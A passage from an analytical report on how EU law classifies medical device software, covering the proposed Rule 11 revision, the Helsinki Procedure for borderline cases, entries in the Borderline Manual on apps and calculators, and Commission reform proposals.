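Lawyers disagree about whether the new wording would achieve that. Gleiss Lutz call it a fundamental change, because software for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment would generally start in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues instead that the amendment largely confirms that almost all such software belongs in class IIa or higher. The outcome probably depends largely on how broadly authorities would interpret the exceptions to class I. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* objects that the terms "inform",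 "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Two of these terms already cause difficulty in the MDCG's grid, and the proposal would put them into the law itself.

The proposal would also move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, which the AI Act amendment did not do. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the move "a disruptive shift". Bitkom supports it but warns that some devices could remain high-risk under Annex III, which would defeat the move's purpose.

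Even without the move to Section B, a less strict Rule 11 would reduce the reach of the AI Act, because any AI software that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). The current Rule 11 and Section A continue to apply until the Parliament and the Council adopt a revision.

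## How disputed products are decided, and the Manual's software cases

National authorities apply the qualification steps and Rule 11 themselves, and they do not always reach the same result. An authority that is unsure about a product can consult the others through the Helsinki Procedure, named after the city where the authorities met in October 2002 and agreed on the first version. The MDCG's *Helsinki Procedure 2021* (2021) sets out the current rules, which the Borderline group revised for the MDR and IVDR.

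### From enquiry to vote

The authority answers most questions from the regulations, an earlier decision or the guidance. It consults the other authorities if the issue is complex, or if a manufacturer or trade association wants an EU-wide opinion. A manufacturer cannot start the procedure itself.

1. The authority emails a standard form to all the others. It describes the product and its intended purpose, gives its own opinion and proposes a solution.
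2. The others have one month to reply. They can agree, disagree or propose something else.
3. Within another month, the initiating authority summarises the replies. A majority view exists if more than 75% of the authorities that gave an opinion agree.
4. If there is a majority view, the initiating authority also drafts an entry for the Manual. Observers receive the draft with a redacted summary, which leaves out the names of the authorities and anything that might identify the manufacturer. Members and observers have one month to comment.
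5. The initiating authority revises the draft, agrees on the text with the Commission and sends it out for a vote. This takes up to five weeks.
6. The authorities have two weeks to accept the entry, reject it or abstain. It passes if at least 75% of the voting authorities are in favour.
7. The initiating authority announces the result within a week. After two more weeks for comments on the wording, the Commission publishes the entry, provided that it agrees.

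The nominal length is five months and two weeks, plus the wait for publication.

Abstentions and failures to reply count as agreement with the majority, but the rule is ambiguous about whether they count towards the percentage an entry needs. For example, if 8 of the 27 authorities accept an entry, 4 reject it and 15 stay silent, the entry fails if only votes cast are counted, because 8 out of 12 is 67%. It passes if the silent authorities are added to the majority, because 23 out of 27 is 85%. The second reading is more likely, since the rule would otherwise have almost no effect. But it would let eight countries settle a question for the whole EU, whereas an ordinary vote in an MDCG working group needs 14.

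### When the authorities disagree

If the first round of replies produces no majority view, the initiating authority circulates its summary without a draft entry. Authorities and observers then have two months to send more information, and the initiating authority has a month to collate it. The Commission puts the case on the agenda of the next authorities-only meeting, and the papers must go out at least a month beforehand. If every step takes its full time, six months pass before the authorities discuss the product.

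If the members reach a preliminary agreement, the initiating authority drafts an entry and the case goes to a vote. If two votes fail, or there is no preliminary agreement, the members can set up a task force, seek more information, or have the Commission ask the EU's agencies for medicines, chemicals or food for an opinion, though none of these agencies is an obvious choice for a dispute about software. The flowchart allows one more discussion after that. The MDCG does not explain what happens if that fails too, but presumably the case ends without an entry.

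The Borderline group can involve the New Technologies group by sending it a technical question or circulating an enquiry to it. A New Technologies member who comes across a disputed product can also tell their country's member of the Borderline group that an enquiry is needed. The country then decides which of its officials will manage the case. The papers go to both groups at the same time, but each country has only one vote.

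### Two software products and a sensor

The current Manual is version 5 of the MDCG's *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026). It has two entries on software and one on a sensor that records data.

The first software product is a smartphone app whose manufacturer intends it to prevent sexually transmitted infections. Users record their test results and share them with a potential partner by scanning a QR code, which adds each person to the other's network. If someone tests positive, the app can send anonymous alerts to people up to two contacts away and advise them on testing. Its "risk calculator" uses sexual habits, the number of connections and infection levels in the network to estimate a user's risk of infection.

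The working group decided that the app is not a medical device. It treated the sharing of results and alerts as communication, which is not enough to make an app a device under MDCG 2019-11. It also decided that the risk calculator did not make the app a device, because the calculation relies mainly on behaviour and "not on physiological parameters". The group therefore considered the calculator an epidemiological tool rather than a means of prevention.

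The other entry concerns medical calculators, which are apps or web pages that offer doctors up to 400 routine calculations. For example, the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner. The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates kidney function and can inform a decision on dialysis. Many of the calculations are simple enough to do on paper.

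The working group found that the calculators are medical devices despite their simplicity, because calculating a score goes beyond a simple search, benefits an individual patient and serves a medical purpose. Rule 11 puts them in class IIa at least. They may belong in a higher class, depending on how much the result matters to the doctor's decision and on the patient's condition.

The sensor goes inside an orthopaedic device such as a scoliosis brace, which is uncomfortable and has to be worn for long periods every day. It logs how long the patient wears the brace by measuring the brace's temperature, which rises close to body temperature during wear. The working group had to decide whether the sensor is an accessory, which would bring it under the MDR even if it is not a device itself. An accessory has to enable a device to fulfil its intended purpose or "specifically and directly assist"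 its medical functionality. The group decided that encouraging patients to wear the brace, or helping doctors to judge whether it works, does neither. It added, without giving a separate reason, that the sensor is not a device on its own.

This entry could help developers of software that only tracks whether patients follow their treatment. It would help much less if the software also recommended changing the treatment, because the software would then provide information for a medical decision.

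### Behaviour and physiological data

Both software products calculate a personal risk score, but only the calculators are devices. The MDR's definition gives little support for separating them by their input data, because it depends on whether the manufacturer intends the software for a medical purpose, such as preventing or predicting disease. The old directive's definition, which the European Commission's *Manual on Borderline and Classification in the Community Regulatory Framework* (2019) reproduces, covered prevention but not prediction or prognosis. An app that estimates someone's risk of catching an infection predicts disease in the ordinary sense, but the working group discussed only prevention.

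The distinction does not fit the calculators well either. The stroke score adds up points for age, sex and existing conditions such as diabetes, so a doctor can work it out without measuring anything. SCORE2, a widely used European calculator of heart disease and stroke risk, combines blood pressure and cholesterol with smoking, which is a behaviour. The infection app takes account of infection levels among the user's contacts, which presumably come from the test results they record.

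The term "epidemiological" also doesn't fit the app well, because the app shows a user their own risk and suggests what to do about it, while epidemiological studies do not benefit a particular patient.

The outcome is easier to defend than the reasoning. If any estimate of risk from behaviour counted as a medical purpose, device law would cover a web page that warns smokers about lung cancer. The consequences for this app would also have been severe. As a device for preventing sexually transmitted diseases, it would have fallen under Rule 15, which also covers contraception, and been placed in class IIb alongside condoms. But the working group could have reached the same result by treating the app as general health advice, without adding a condition that the definition lacks.

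Neither outcome depends on whether the algorithm learns from data. The calculators use published formulas, but a neural network that estimated stroke risk for the same doctors would go through the same steps and end up in class IIa or higher. The infection app would presumably stay outside device law if a trained model produced its score. The line between behaviour and physiology matters more for AI than for formulas, because developers can train models on almost any kind of data. A company whose software predicts depression from phone use could cite the infection app and argue that the software only analyses behaviour. An authority could reply with the MDCG's example of class IIb software that scores depression from symptoms. The Manual doesn't settle which comparison is better.

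### The older Manual

Under the directives that preceded the MDR and IVDR, the Manual had a section of 12 entries on software and mobile apps. The last version under those directives was 1.22, from May 2019. According to Citeline's *Controversial Contraception Apps Among New Entries On EU Borderline Manual*, the fertility products were added in version 1.20, after a controversy over a smartphone-based product that already had a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a device meets EU rules.

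The table lists all 12 products. The last column applies the MDR's rules to the descriptions in the old Manual, so it is an estimate and not a decision by any authority.

| Product | Outcome in 2019 | Likely outcome under the MDR |
|---|---|---|
| App that assesses the probability that a mole is a melanoma | Class I | Class IIa to III |
| Games and exercises for cognitive rehabilitation, with progress reports for clinicians | Class I | Probably class IIa |
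| App that processes ECGs for doctors | Class IIa | Class IIa or higher |
| Software that checks a patient's medicines for interactions | Device, no class given | Class IIa or higher |
| Hospital monitoring platform that can delay alarms | Device, in the class of the equipment it influences | Probably the same |
| Thermometer that calculates fertile days, for conception only | Class I | Probably class I |
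| The same thermometer, also for contraception | Class IIb | Class IIb |
| App for conception and contraception using data that the user enters | Class IIb | Class IIb |
| Software that gives the stage of a cancer from three entries | Not a device | Possibly a device |
| App that stores pictures of moles | Not a device | Not a device |
| Atlas of human anatomy | Not a device | Not a device |
| App for notes and pictures during childbirth | Not a device | Not a device |

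Rule 11 makes the largest difference to the app that assesses moles. In 2019 its manufacturer could assess it alone, although a wrong answer might lead someone to ignore a cancer. It would now be in at least class IIa because it provides information for a diagnosis, and class III is possible because a missed melanoma can kill. When the two mole apps entered the Manual, RAPS had warned that the MDR might change some classes. Of the fertility products, the two for contraception stay in class IIb under Rule 15, and the thermometer used only for conception probably stays in class I.

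The cancer staging software is the hardest case to decide. The user enters the tumour's size, the lymph nodes involved and whether the cancer has spread, and the software returns the stage from an international guideline. The old working group called this a simple search. The entry on medical calculators suggests it is more than that, because those products, like the staging software, use published formulas and tables, and doctors use the results to choose a treatment. A manufacturer could still argue that looking up a stage is not a calculation.

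Another section of the old Manual covered the product closest to today's imaging AI, a system for storing and viewing medical images. One version of the system could automatically detect possible lesions, and it could be in class IIa if it allowed direct diagnosis.

The MDCG's *Background note on the use of the Manual on borderline and classification* says that the old Manual will remain available while devices CE-marked under the directives are on the market. The last transitional periods for medical devices end in December 2028. Until then, a reader can find the mole app in class I in one official manual and no mention of it in the other.

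This gap affects products such as Skinive's app for analysing images of skin. The company, which is registered in Malta, describes the app as a class I device under the MDR and says it is for monitoring and documentation, not diagnosis (Skinive, 2025). The classification may be right, since it starts from the intended purpose. But neither entry in the old Manual quite matches an app that analyses images without claiming to diagnose, and the new Manual has no entry on skin apps.

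### How thin the record is

Version 5 of the Manual includes 29 products, though its index lists only 28 because it omits covers for examination tables. Two of the 29 are software, and the working group describes neither as AI. The medical calculators are the only entry under Rule 11. All seven sections on classification under the IVDR are empty. The old Manual had 112 entries, though a few products appeared twice.

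Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Borderline Manual for Medical Devices* also contrasts the old software section with the few digital health examples in the new series. In *The European Commission gives clarity on borderline cases*, van Raamsdonk (2026) found version 5 "quite succinct" compared with its predecessor. RAPS's *MDCG updates guidance on device classification, EMDN and supply disruptions* lists nasal saline solutions and products for administering medicines among the additions in version 5.

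The Helsinki Procedure requires the European Commission to update the Manual every three months. The Commission announced version 1 on 7 September 2022, and version 2 followed that December. The Romanian authority, ANMDMR (2023), reported that version 3 came out on 27 September 2023 with new entries that included sensors. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Revised EU Manual on Device Classification* (2025) dates version 4 to September 2025, two years later. Version 5 appeared in April 2026. By then the Commission had issued four updates instead of the 14 it would have issued on the planned schedule.

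The amount of work that falls on one authority is probably part of the explanation. The country that starts a case has to write the enquiry, summarise up to 26 replies, redact the summary, draft the entry and organise the vote. If it does nothing for more than three months and does not request an extension, the case goes to the archive. A country that wants to deal with one app on its own market has little reason to take this on. The examples in MDCG 2019-11 may also have reduced the need for separate decisions on software.

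Outsiders cannot tell how many cases have failed, because only members and observers of the Borderline group can see the Commission's list showing the status of every enquiry. That list could include a dispute about a diagnostic chatbot that is still open or that the authorities abandoned.

### Binding decisions and the notified bodies' proposal

The MDR also lets the Commission make binding decisions. Under Article 4, a member state can ask it to determine whether a product, or a group of products, falls within the definition of a medical device or accessory. The Commission can also act on its own initiative. In either case, it consults the MDCG and then decides by an implementing act, which applies throughout the EU. Article 51 provides the same route for deciding a device's class.

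Article 51 also covers disputes between a manufacturer and its notified body about a device's class. The competent authority of the country where the manufacturer is based decides these disputes. This does not help with software that a manufacturer has wrongly placed in class I, because in most such cases there is no notified body to object, and the error is found only if an authority notices it.

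In Team-NB's *Notified Bodies Top 5 topics*, slides for an MDCG meeting on 14 October 2024, notified bodies proposed a simpler system, with a single process and committee for all qualification and classification questions. The committee would quickly publish its decisions in a public register, which would replace both the Manual and the Helsinki Procedure. That November, Team-NB (2024) suggested that the existing Borderline group could adopt a new mechanism for classification disputes, which could also replace the Manual.

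A register would address the delays in publication. The notified bodies' wish to supply expert opinions to the committee is more questionable. These bodies know more than most about how manufacturers apply the rules, but they also earn fees from devices above class I, so they have an interest in how products are classified. The MDCG does not appear to have replied publicly.

### What COM(2025) 1023 would change

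The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would meet some of these demands, although it does not create a single committee. It would allow a manufacturer, developer, notified body or authority to ask an expert panel whether a product is a medical device. These panels of scientific and clinical advisers already exist under the MDR. A software developer would no longer need to persuade an authority to start an enquiry, and could ask before the product goes on sale.

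An authority that wanted to declare a CE-marked product outside the MDR would have to consult the other authorities. A reasoned objection from one of them would be enough to send the case to an expert panel, replacing the 75% threshold. The panel's opinion would not be binding, but the authority would have to give it "utmost consideration". A member state could then request a binding decision from the Commission. The proposed articles on this procedure do not mention the MDCG, which the Commission must consult today.

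The duty to consult would not cover the opposite case, in which a company sells software as a wellness product without a CE mark and an authority believes it is a medical device. The authorities would still have to coordinate, and any of them could ask a panel for an opinion.

Osborne Clarke's *Planned EU medtech changes and codified Helsinki procedure support consistent qualification* (2026) describes two new procedures planned for disputes about class. One would apply to disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies, and the other to CE-marked devices that an authority thinks are in the wrong class. An authority could use the second against software that its manufacturer had placed in class I. In both procedures, the authority would consult the other member states on a draft decision within 30 days. If none objected, it would decide within 90 days of the referral. If any objected,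 an expert panel would have 30 days to give an opinion on the class.

Authorities would have to publish the results of their coordination and the panels' opinions, except for confidential information. Publication would no longer depend on a vote to add an entry to the Manual. Osborne Clarke expects the published material to build up a kind of case law, which would make decisions on new products easier to predict but exceptions harder to obtain.

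Expert panels are a sensible choice for classification, because doctors are well placed to judge how likely a wrong result from a mole app is to cause a death. They have less of an advantage in deciding whether an estimate of infection risk based on behaviour has a medical purpose, which is mainly a question about what the law means.
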